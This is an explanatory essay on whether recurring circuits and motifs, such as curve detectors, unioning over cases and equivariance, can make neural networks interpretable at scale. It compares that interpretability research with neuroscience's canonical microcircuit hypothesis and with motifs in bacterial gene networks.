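# Whether repeated computational motifs make neural networks interpretable at scale

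## Circuits, motifs and three kinds of repetition

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by breaking it into parts and working out what they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it may widen as models grow.

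One hope for interpreting large neural networks is that they consist of a modest number of parts that recur many times. A researcher who explained each part once would then have explained it everywhere. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar idea about the brain, that the cerebral cortex repeats one basic wiring pattern, called the canonical microcircuit. Much of the disagreement about both ideas comes from people meaning different things by "repeats".

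### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Activity in an earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over a very large number of examples to reduce the network's errors. Researchers don't choose the final weights, so they don't know in advance what any particular neuron will do.

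Most language models are transformers, which receive text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For example, given the text "The first name is Barack and the surname is", a model might correctly continue with "Obama".

Each token has its own residual stream, a long list of numbers that begins as a code for that token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but every layer takes information from it and adds a result back. At the end, the model converts the last token's stream into a score for every possible next token. The paper shows that a model with no layers in between could learn only which token tends to follow which. That would be enough to put "Obama" directly after "Barack", but it fails on the longer sentence, where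 the last token is "is".

The model therefore needs an attention head, the component that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. The head determines which earlier tokens to draw on, here "Barack", and separately determines what to copy from them. Once information about "Barack" has reached the final position, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons can act on it. These are ordinary neurons of the kind described above, and they work on one position at a time. Some of them might respond to "Barack" together with a request for a surname by adding a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of "Obama". A real model may well divide the work less neatly.

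### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or of a politician's name in a text. Networks sometimes represent a feature with a single neuron, but often use a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons. The term is widely used, but its definition is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they admitted it was slightly circular.

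A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features or components and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The idea in its current form comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons detects cars through incoming weights that are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and for wheels at the bottom. In the "Barack" example, the circuit would consist of the attention head, the MLP neurons that favour "Obama", and the path between them.

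Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues also found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to trace because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

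The leading explanation has been superposition, the proposal that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because activity in one feature looks like faint activity in others, but this matters little if the features rarely occur together.

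*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this would carry over to real networks. The role of superposition in those networks is still disputed, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now rejects the reading of InceptionV1 that he helped write.

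Researchers who accepted superposition needed a way to undo it, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vector a holds the activations, each d is the dictionary direction for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction in which nearly all f values are zero. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

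### Two ways to test a claim about a circuit

Plausible explanations of a circuit are easy to invent, so researchers test them by intervening in the network. The simpler intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove or overwrite a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. If the model stops predicting "Obama" when a researcher ablates one attention head, the prediction depended on that head.

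The reverse inference is weaker, because a model can keep working without a component that contributes if other components do the same thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Switching them off one at a time could easily have suggested that none of them mattered.

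Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, say "The first name is Barack…" and "The first name is Angela…", and copies the activations of one component from the second run into the first. If the prediction moves from "Obama" toward "Merkel", that component carried information about the first name. Repeating this for every component maps where the information travels. A good account of a circuit should also predict the results of changes that nobody has yet made. Olah and colleagues consider such accounts falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

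### The cortex

The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of tissue, a few millimetres thick, that forms the outer surface of the brain in humans and other mammals. It has up to six layers, numbered I to VI from the surface inward, which differ in their cell types and connections. These cortical layers resemble the layers of an artificial network mostly in name, because signals do not pass through them in numerical order and the layers together make up a single patch of cortex.

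Cortical neurons come in two broad classes. Excitatory cells, the large majority, make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and many of them send long fibres to other parts of the brain. Inhibitory cells make their targets less likely to fire, and mostly act nearby. A single artificial neuron can do both, since it can have positive weights to some neurons and negative weights to others.

The cortex is divided across its surface into areas, each with its own structure, connections and functions. The best-known example is the primary visual area, V1; other areas deal with hearing, touch or the control of movement. Most information from the senses reaches the cortex through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* (Shamir and Assaf, 2023) gives a simplified scheme in which input from the thalamus arrives in layer IV of the cortex, which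 projects to layers II and III. These project to layers V and VI, which send signals back to the thalamus. The scheme leaves out all connections between different parts of the cortex.

### Motifs, universality and reuse

The literature conflates different kinds of repetition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define motifs as patterns repeated within a network that also emerge across different models and tasks, which combines three separate claims. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, more carefully separates patterns that repeat inside one network from patterns that repeat across networks. A pattern that appears many times in a network must also be distinguished from a single circuit that the network uses for many purposes.

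A motif is an abstract pattern of connection that recurs in many circuits, usually within one network. Olah and colleagues took the term from biology, and one of their examples is "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. The two inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. The same pattern could serve for any object that comes in distinct versions. Each instance would have its own neurons and weights, but an investigator who had understood one would know what to expect of the next. They would still have to find each instance and identify the features it connects. Knowing the motif helps most where the instances differ only in something simple such as orientation, a kind of regularity known as equivariance.

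Universality is the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form in separately trained networks, as curve detectors seem to do in several image models, though Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for this anecdotal. Universality would not shorten the analysis of the first model, but it would save work on every later one, which matters when companies replace their models every few months. How much work it would save depends on which form of the hypothesis is true. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong form, in which the same core features and circuits always appear, from a weak form, in which networks converge on similar principles but implement them differently depending on architecture or random starting point. Under the weak form, an investigator knows roughly what to look for in a new model but still has to trace the circuit again.

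Reuse means that one circuit or component serves several tasks, languages or kinds of input within a single network. The attention head that fetches "Barack" might also fetch the name of a city when the model has to supply the country, using the same weights rather than a second copy of the head. Explaining the head for surnames would then explain much of how the model handles countries, so the number of tasks could grow much faster than the number of circuits. But a component may do different jobs in different contexts, so finding the same head active in two tasks does not establish that it performs the same computation in both.

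None of these kinds of repetition implies the others. A network could contain many copies of a motif that no other network has. Two networks could share a circuit that occurs once in each and does only one thing. A circuit could serve many tasks in one model and have no counterpart in another. The canonical microcircuit is a claim about a motif, namely that different cortical areas contain separate copies of the same wiring. The claim doesn't specify what each copy computes.

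### What "interpretable at scale" means

Most detailed explanations come from small and mid-sized models performing narrow tasks. Examining attention heads one by one is no longer feasible in models of 70 billion parameters or more, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes circuit discovery as heavily manual but suggests that transferring knowledge between models could speed it up greatly.

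In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discusses a sparse autoencoder that extracted 13 million features from one of the company's Claude models. Some represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The model also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners there, but the autoencoder had no features for them, and Olah guessed that the true total was at least a hundred times larger. Examining just the 13 million for ten minutes each would take one person over a thousand working years.

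A network is interpretable at scale if the effort of explaining it grows much more slowly than the network does. This is a claim about growth, and it is stricter than the claim that repetition helps. Suppose that a network contains *N* circuits which follow only *K* distinct patterns, that explaining a pattern from scratch costs *c*, and that recognising and checking one instance of a known pattern costs *r*. Explaining every circuit separately costs *Nc*. With motifs the cost is

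*Kc* + *Nr*

Suppose a network has a million circuits that fall into a thousand patterns, and that explaining a pattern takes one working day and checking an instance takes one minute. Explaining every circuit separately would take a million working days, while explaining the patterns and checking the instances would take about 3,100. Checking accounts for about 2,100 of those days, and it would take ten times as long in a network ten times larger, even with no new patterns. For the total to grow slowly, *K* has to grow slowly and investigators also need a way to avoid the checking effort *r* for every instance, perhaps by checking only a sample.

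Olah treats having AI systems do the interpreting as a separate route to understanding large models. He would prefer an analysis that humans can carry out themselves, partly because it is unclear whether we should trust one AI to audit another. Automation lowers *c* and *r*, possibly by a great deal, but it does not change *K*, so a network that is easy to inspect because AI does the work need not have any repeated structure.

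The sum also assumes that the patterns cover the network. If recurring parts account for a tenth of what a model does, a short explanation of those parts leaves the other nine tenths unexplained. Even a complete list of parts would not by itself show how they combine to produce the behaviour of the whole model. Olah identifies this as the difficulty that remains after researchers have broken a very large model into understandable pieces.

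## The proposal that the cortex repeats one circuit

People use the cortex to see, hear, plan and move, yet its areas look much alike under a microscope. One proposed explanation, the canonical microcircuit hypothesis, is that these areas repeat the same basic wiring, which is useful for many kinds of information.

### Mountcastle's columns

In 1957 the American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle reported that cells in the touch area of the cat's cortex form vertical columns. Each column is at most half a millimetre wide, and all its cells respond to touch at the same site on the skin. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel soon found columns in the visual cortex too.

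Mountcastle later generalized from such findings. In a 1978 essay, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he proposed that local modules process information in a qualitatively similar way throughout the neocortex, the six-layered part that makes up most of the human cortex. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". On this view, areas differ more in their inputs and outputs than in how they work internally. The auditory cortex deals with sound because its input comes from the ear, and the motor cortex controls movement because of where its output goes. Mountcastle concluded that finding out how the local circuit works in any one area would reveal a great deal about all the others.

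How much Mountcastle's proposal would reveal depends on how strictly one reads it. Jeff Hawkins, who made Mountcastle's essay central to a theory of intelligence, takes it to say that every area of the cortex runs the same algorithm. The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed only that the areas have a similar processing function. If the areas ran exactly the same algorithm, a researcher could predict the output of an unstudied area from its input. If they were only qualitatively similar, the researcher would know only what sort of operation to look for.

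Columns are an awkward choice for the repeated unit because their widths vary. Plebe (2018), in *The search of "canonical" explanations for the cerebral cortex*, points out that columns for eye preference in the visual cortex are about 500 micrometres wide, while columns for edge orientation in the same tissue are about 100. Researchers added minicolumns, macrocolumns and hypercolumns to account for the different sizes. The broader idea of a repeated circuit could still hold, because a wiring pattern doesn't need a fixed width.

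### The circuit in the cat's visual cortex

Mountcastle had not specified a circuit. Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge (1989) proposed one in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex*, which gave the hypothesis its name. They worked on V1, then by far the best understood cortical area, in anaesthetised cats. They used a fine glass pipette to record the voltage inside single cells while sending a very short electric pulse down the fibres that run from the thalamus to V1. Where possible, they then filled the cell with a marker, and they were able to identify the shape and depth of 20 cells.

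An electric pulse is nothing like a natural image, but it should work in any cortical area. Nobody knew what natural stimulus would drive many of the other areas. With a pulse, other researchers could therefore repeat the test elsewhere.

All 53 cells showed excitation first and then inhibition that lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds and stopped any spontaneous firing. Douglas and colleagues looked for the simplest circuit that would behave this way, treating each population of similar cells as one unit with an average firing rate. A model with one excitatory and one inhibitory population reproduced the general pattern but not the timing. Inhibition peaked roughly 110 milliseconds after the pulse in excitatory cells of layers II and III, and much sooner in those of layers V and VI.

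They therefore split the excitatory cells into a superficial and a deep population, making three populations with the inhibitory cells. The timing was right when fast inhibition was four times as strong in the deep cells as in the superficial ones. The team had not marked any of the excitatory cells typical of cortical layer IV, and assumed that these cells belonged in the superficial population because most of their output goes there.

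In the finished model, a pulse from the thalamus weakly excites all three populations, and the deep cells receive the weakest input. The excitatory cells then excite one another, which adds far more excitation than the thalamus supplied. They also drive the inhibitory cells, which suppress them in turn, first through a fast type of receptor and then through a slow type whose effect lasts about 200 milliseconds.

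A simplified equation shows how a weak input can have a large effect. It leaves out inhibition, delays and the threshold for firing, all of which the 1989 model includes. Let *I* be a steady input from the thalamus, *r* the firing rate that the excitatory cells settle at, and *a* the fraction of their activity that they feed back to themselves:

r = I + ar,  so  r = I / (1 − a)

If *a* is 0.8, an input of 1 produces a rate of 5. The thalamus supplies one fifth of the excitation and the cortical cells supply the rest. The rate is sensitive to *a*, falling to 2.5 when *a* is 0.6 and rising to 10 when *a* is 0.9. If *a* were 1 or more, activity would grow without limit, so a real circuit with strong feedback needs inhibition to stay stable. Plebe credits later work by Douglas and Martin with showing that small changes in inhibitory feedback can also greatly change how strongly the circuit responds.

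The best evidence for the amplification comes from drug experiments. In the model, excitation from the thalamus arrives first, and excitation from other cortical cells follows a few milliseconds later. When Douglas and colleagues blocked the fast inhibition, the later part of the response grew and the earliest part hardly changed, as one would expect if inhibition mainly restrains the excitation that cortical cells give each other. These tests are stronger evidence than the model's match with the original recordings, because the team had adjusted the model to fit those recordings. But all the data came from one area of one species, and the team said only that similar responses elsewhere would suggest similar circuitry.

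### The general version of 2004

Fifteen years later, Douglas and Martin (2004) asked in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex* how far the circuit generalises. They started from a route that Gilbert and Wiesel had traced in the cat's V1. The route follows Shamir and Assaf's simplified scheme as far as layer V, then continues to layer VI and loops back to layer IV.

Douglas and Martin found the same basic pattern in the visual, auditory and motor cortex of primates and, from more limited data, in the whisker area of rodent cortex. The inhibitory cells also had characteristic shapes and targets in every area anatomists had examined. Douglas and Martin reject the objection that these similarities might be incidental and that experience might build a different circuit for each area's needs, although Plebe quotes this objection as their own view.

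They also had better estimates of how weak the thalamic input is. Synapses from the thalamus make up less than 10% of the excitatory synapses in layer IV of V1 in cats and monkeys, even though most thalamic fibres end there. Each has at most about twice the effect of a synapse from a local excitatory cell, which is too little to make up for their small number. Their preferred explanation was still that recurrent connections amplify the input.

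Douglas and Martin usually see differences between areas or species as variations on a theme. Cats and rats have two basic types of excitatory cell in cortical layer VI, while the macaque's V1 has eight subtypes, which they sort into the same two groups. They liken the difference between cat and monkey to that between a grandfather clock and a Swiss chronometer. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a limit, because someone who had studied only grandfather clocks would understand the principle of a chronometer but couldn't repair one.

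The generalisation is mostly about which cells connect to which. The review acknowledges that nobody had matched Gilbert and Wiesel's achievement in any other area, and that there were no estimates of how many synapses each class of excitatory cell contributes to each cortical layer. These numbers matter in a circuit that depends on feedback. In the equation above, two areas with the same wiring diagram would respond very differently if *a* were 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other.

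### What the circuit might compute

Even a complete wiring diagram would not establish what the circuit is for. Douglas and Martin propose, as a tentative hypothesis, that it selects among interpretations of its input. In their account, superficial cells excite one another and also compete through shared inhibition, so the group with the most support stays active and the others become less active. Theorists call this a soft winner-take-all mechanism. The deep cells then send the result to parts of the brain that control action.

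Predictive coding is a different proposal, in which each area sends the area below it a prediction of the lower area's activity. The lower area subtracts this prediction from its actual activity and sends back only the error, which the higher area uses to improve its next prediction. Bastos, Usrey and colleagues (2012), in *Canonical Microcircuits for Predictive Coding*, mapped these steps onto the canonical microcircuit, proposing that superficial excitatory cells send the errors up and deep ones send the predictions down.

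The anatomy fits this fairly well. Douglas and Martin report that connections to higher areas come mainly from cortical layer III, and connections to lower areas mainly from layers V and VI. But they use much the same anatomy to support their own account of selection. The wiring is compatible with both accounts, so knowing it would not settle what the cortex computes.

Carandini and Heeger (2012), in *Normalization as a Canonical Neural Computation*, started from the computation instead. They proposed that many neurons perform divisive normalisation, which means that a neuron's response equals its own input divided by the combined activity of a pool of neurons. Plebe gives a version of their formula:

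y = γx₀ᵖ / (kᵖ + x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)

Here y is the response, x₀ is the input that drives the neuron, and x₁ to xₙ are the inputs to the pool. The constants γ, k and p set the size and shape of the response, and researchers fit them to their measurements.

Suppose γ is 10, k is 1 and p is 2, and the pool contains the neuron and one neighbour. If both receive an input of 3, the neuron's response is 4.7. Doubling both inputs raises it only to 4.9, but doubling the neuron's own input alone raises it to 7.8. The neuron therefore responds mainly to how strong its input is relative to its neighbour's. In vision, this would help it signal a pattern similarly in dim and bright parts of a scene.

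Carandini and Heeger reviewed evidence for normalisation in V1 and several other areas. They presented normalisation as one of a small set of canonical computations. They thought it unlikely that one mechanism produces it in every system and species, so two areas could follow the same formula with different circuits.

### Why one block might be enough

Under the strictest reading of the hypothesis, there is only one pattern, so *K* = 1 in the total effort *Kc* + *Nr*. Neuroscientists would have to make the large effort *c* only once, and they could choose where. V1 is convenient because experimenters control exactly what an animal sees. What they learned there would apply to areas involved in language or planning, which are much harder to study.

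The repetition could extend across species. *Circuits of Neocortex*, a summary from the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, which Douglas and Martin helped to found, describes the local circuits of human neocortex as very similar to those of a mouse. The neocortex makes up over 80% of the human brain's volume, so a circuit that explained all of it would explain much of the brain.

In *Unified Theory of Neocortical Microcircuit*, Bennett adds an argument from evolution. The human neocortex grew almost threefold in about three million years, which was probably too little time for new circuitry to evolve. This makes it plausible that the new tissue repeated old circuits, but it does not show that the old areas all had the same circuit. Bennett also cites experiments in which visual input redirected to the auditory cortex seemed to turn it into visual cortex.

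Some researchers already skip this checking. Shamir and Assaf describe a model of connections between cortical layers across the whole human brain, built from scans of 30 healthy people. The scans cannot show the wiring inside each region, so Shamir and Assaf assume that it follows the canonical microcircuit. This reduces the checking effort *r* to zero, but the model cannot reveal a region that is wired differently.

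In Mountcastle's version of the proposal, cortical areas differ mainly in their inputs and outputs. Researchers who understood the repeated circuit would still have to trace those connections for every area, and there may be hundreds.

### From named cells to formulas

Plebe traces how the supposedly repeated unit became more abstract. The theorist David Marr made the first attempt to describe it in 1970. He worked out mathematically how a brain might sort events into classes, for example by grouping different sightings of a poodle, and then assigned the steps to known types of cortical cell. Far too little was known about the cortex's anatomy to guide this matching. Within a few years Marr had concluded that it was a mistake to look for a general theory before solving particular problems.

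Later proposals began with biology. Gordon Shepherd built a basic circuit from recognised cell types, and Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge reduced theirs to three populations of neurons. Plebe notes that a population in such a model is already an average, with no definite number of cells or location.

More detailed anatomy showed a complicated circuit. In 2004 Binzegger, Douglas and Martin used 39 reconstructed neurons to estimate the connections among 14 cell types, and each type received synapses from 12 others on average. Haeusler and Maass simulated about 500 neurons wired according to similar statistics, and the network did better on simple tasks than one with random wiring. But a scrambled network in which each neuron kept its original number of connections did almost as well. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from how many connections each neuron had, with little added by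 the specific pattern of connections between cortical layers.

Kouh and Poggio moved further from anatomy in 2008 with a single equation that can produce several operations. One choice of exponents gives normalisation, and another gives a response close to the largest input. The exponents do not correspond to anything physical in the cortex. Carandini and Heeger then abandoned the search for one circuit, and some theorists now expect a varied collection of reusable operations.

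This shift changes what a researcher would gain from understanding the repeated part once. If they understood a shared circuit, they could predict how blocking inhibitory cells would affect a new area. A shared formula would tell them the likely form of the response, but they would still have to measure the constants, identify what the inputs represent and find the cells responsible. In V1 alone, the fitted value of p ranges from 1.0 to 3.5. Plebe concludes that these formulas explain little until someone connects them to a mechanism.

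Plebe's main criticism is that the circuits and the formulas both describe an adult cortex and ignore how it developed. Some columns in V1 respond only to edges of a particular orientation. He argues that replacing every synaptic strength in such a column with the average would remove that preference, and with it the function that researchers wanted to explain. A canonical circuit built from averages leaves out these individual strengths. He would look instead for shared rules of development, a direction that Douglas and Martin had themselves recommended by 2016. A researcher who knew those rules would understand how any area comes to be wired, but would still have to examine each area to find out what it had learned.

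## The case for explaining a recurring circuit once

Artificial networks are better than the cortex for testing whether one explanation can cover many copies of a circuit, because researchers can read every weight and rerun the network as often as they like. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI used this access to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They concluded that many of its neurons are variants of one another, and that researchers can often explain the variants together.

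### Three claims about neural networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of a neural network, that researchers can study the circuits connecting them just as rigorously, and that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and modelled them on three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept versions of the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also prove wrong.

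Universality was the claim with the least support. The team had found curve detectors in several image models, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They had also repeatedly found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. They called this evidence anecdotal. Neurons in two models can be highly correlated and still represent different things, such as the texture of fur and the body of a dog. A proper test would first establish what the features are and then show that the same pattern of weights produces them in each model.

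Olah and colleagues also expected that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, but they wanted a good stock of well-understood circuits first.

### Motifs in gene networks

The word "motif" comes from systems biology. A bacterium controls its genes with proteins called transcription factors, which switch particular genes on or off. Some of those genes produce other transcription factors, so the system forms a network. In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) set out to break one such network into basic building blocks.

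The 2002 study looked for small wiring patterns that occur far more often than chance would produce. A review of a textbook by Uri Alon, who worked on the study, gives figures for an *E. coli* network with 424 nodes and 519 connections. One pattern of three genes, the feed-forward loop, occurs 42 times, compared with about 1.7 times in a random network.

In a feed-forward loop, gene X regulates gene Y, and X and Y both regulate gene Z. If Z needs both X and Y, then when a signal activates X, Z starts only after enough of Y's protein has built up. A brief signal ends before Z starts. When a long signal ends, X stops working and Z shuts down at once. The loop therefore responds only to signals that last. In the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose, experimenters measured a delay of about 20 minutes, roughly as long as the stray signals the bacterium meets in nature.

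A biologist who finds this loop in another organism has a good first guess about what it does. That guess can be right even when the loop is part of a larger network. Several linked feed-forward loops control how the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* turns into a spore, and each seems to behave as it would alone. The loop also appears to have evolved independently many times, because loops that control similar genes in different organisms often use unrelated regulators. The equivalent for neural networks would be universality, in which separate training runs arrive at the same circuit.

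The same wiring can have different functions, though. If either X or Y is enough to switch on Z, the delay comes when the signal stops. This happens in the genes that build the bacterium's flagella, where the delay is about an hour. Each of the three connections can also be positive or negative, which gives eight types of loop. According to *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, types in which the direct and indirect routes have opposite effects may speed up the response of Z. Simulations of another common motif, in which two regulators both control the same two genes, produced opposite behaviours under different settings. Recognising a motif narrows down what an instance might do, but a biologist still has to examine the instance.

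Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea but recognised their motifs by eye, from what the connected features meant, without comparing the motifs' frequency with a random baseline. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (Zambra, Maritan and Testolin, 2019) examines whether Alon's kind of motif emerges in an artificial network during training. Such motifs are harder to define there than in a bacterium because each neuron starts out connected to every neuron in the neighbouring layers, so any pattern has to come from the strengths of the connections.

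*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* quotes Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who recognised a feed-forward loop in a language model, where one feature influenced another along several paths of different lengths. The loop's biological explanation can't be assumed to apply there, because a transformer has no protein that takes 20 minutes to build up. Whether the loop does similar filtering in some other way is an open question.

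### Curve detectors and rotating weights

Olah's team studied the motif of equivariance most closely. In this motif, transforming the input has the same effect as switching between neurons. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curved edges in a different orientation. When the researchers gradually rotated images that activated one of these neurons, its activity fell and the next neuron's rose. Simple drawings of curves could also raise the neurons' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs.

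Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express the relationship with the standard definition of equivariance:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a rotation. The left side gives the activations for the rotated image. The right side takes the activations for the original image and moves each one to the neuron for the rotated orientation. If the two sides are equal, rotating the image changes only which neurons respond. The equation holds approximately in InceptionV1.

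The weights have the same rotational symmetry. The ten neurons take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The connection from an early detector to a later one is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in a small patch of the image. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds most when the early detector is active at every point of that curve. An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the curve. For a later neuron whose preferred curve is rotated by 90 degrees, the pattern of weights is also rotated by 90 degrees.

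Olah and colleagues state the general condition as an equality between weights:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here a is an earlier feature, b is a later one, and T is a transformation such as a quarter turn. The condition means that applying T to both features doesn't change the weight of the connection between them. For example, the weights from an early detector for curves that open upward to its later counterpart should match the weights from an early detector for curves that open left to its own counterpart, once the grid has been turned.

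Explaining a recurring circuit once could reduce the number of connections researchers need to study. Four early and four later detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart, have 16 connections between them. These connections are of only four kinds, depending on how the later detector is oriented relative to the early one: the same way, a quarter turn one way, a quarter turn the other way, or opposite. Researchers who understood one connection of each kind would understand all 16. With ten evenly spaced orientations in each layer, ten connections would account for 100. These are best cases. Olah and colleagues chose the four detectors in their example for their clean weights and even spacing, and the full family is less regular.

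They also found transformations other than rotation. The weights that assemble small curves into a small circle recur in a later layer, where they assemble large curves into a large circle. Some families of colour detectors vary by hue. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs more common. A few families vary in ways that have no simple geometry, such as snout length in dog detectors.

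In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also tested their account of the curve family by using the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's weights to set the weights of a new network by hand. Its neurons responded to artificial curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is good evidence that one explanation captures what the family mainly does, but weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because artificial curves would not reveal whether a neuron also responds to something unusual in photographs.

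### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Unioning over cases is a looser motif. In the dog-head circuit, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads run side by side through three layers before they merge. Some neurons in these pathways respond to a head attached to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. Where the pathways merge, their positive weights extend in different directions from the centre, so both snouts can end up at the same point.

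Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that InceptionV1 had learned this method when it could have used a much cruder one and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also note that some eye, fur and snout detectors bypass the two pathways and influence the final neurons directly.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports the same motif near the start of the network. Edge detectors in the first layer usually come in pairs, such as one for an edge that is dark on the left and one for an edge that is dark on the right. Neurons in the second layer take positive input from both, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark.

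The edge circuit and the dog circuit share only this general plan, so understanding one saves little work on the other. Within the dog circuit, understanding the left-facing pathway saves more work, because the right-facing pathway is roughly its mirror image.

### A network with rotation built in

Olah and colleagues worried that they might be seeing patterns that weren't there. So they predicted that if the rotated families in InceptionV1 were real, a network that had to use rotated copies would learn the same families.

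Olah and colleagues trained such a network on the same kind of photographs. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond identically at every rotation. They did not tune the network, and it classified images very badly. It still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors and of several other large families, including neurons for object boundaries and for the way fur parts.

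The prediction could have failed, because the new network might have copied entirely different features. Its success suggests that these families do not depend on one particular architecture. But the researchers judged the resemblance by eye and had imposed the copying themselves, so the experiment cannot show how exact the copies in InceptionV1 are.

Convolutional image networks such as InceptionV1 have an exact translation symmetry by design. They apply the same weights at every position in the image, so a researcher needs to study only one detector for each kind of curve. Olah and colleagues consider this one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, because they say a biological visual system has tens of thousands of translated copies of each feature. They hope that building in more symmetries could make early vision another ten times simpler.

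### Finding the families

Olah and colleagues concede two limits when the symmetry isn't built into the network. Researchers have to find the families of neurons, and the team spent a lot of time poring through neurons to do so. The copies may also be inexact, so someone who treats a neuron as a copy could miss a slight difference in its wiring or a small exception.

Even the curve family is irregular. Its ten neurons leave several gaps in the range of orientations, two of them large. Other neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024) suspected in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that the irregularity came partly from looking at single neurons. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's activations and found new curve features in several of the gaps.

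One of the double-curve neurons split mainly into three features. Two each responded to a single curve, and the third still responded to both. The third became weaker when Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time, which suggests it was partly an artifact of the method. On this evidence, the family's features are more regular than its neurons. But Gorton presents these results as early examples and did not systematically check how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

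Sorting neurons into families by hand is also subjective. For their overview of early vision, Olah and colleagues grouped the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. They suspected some of the groups were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or groups they had little confidence in. They had spent only a few minutes on some neurons.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automates the search. The method makes 32 versions of each image, using 16 rotations and their mirror images. It trains a dictionary of features to predict the network's activations for all 32 versions from the activations for the original alone. Each feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version. Rotating a feature amounts to shifting its blocks, so a computer can try every shift and measure how closely one feature matches another. Features that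 match well after a shift probably belong to the same family.

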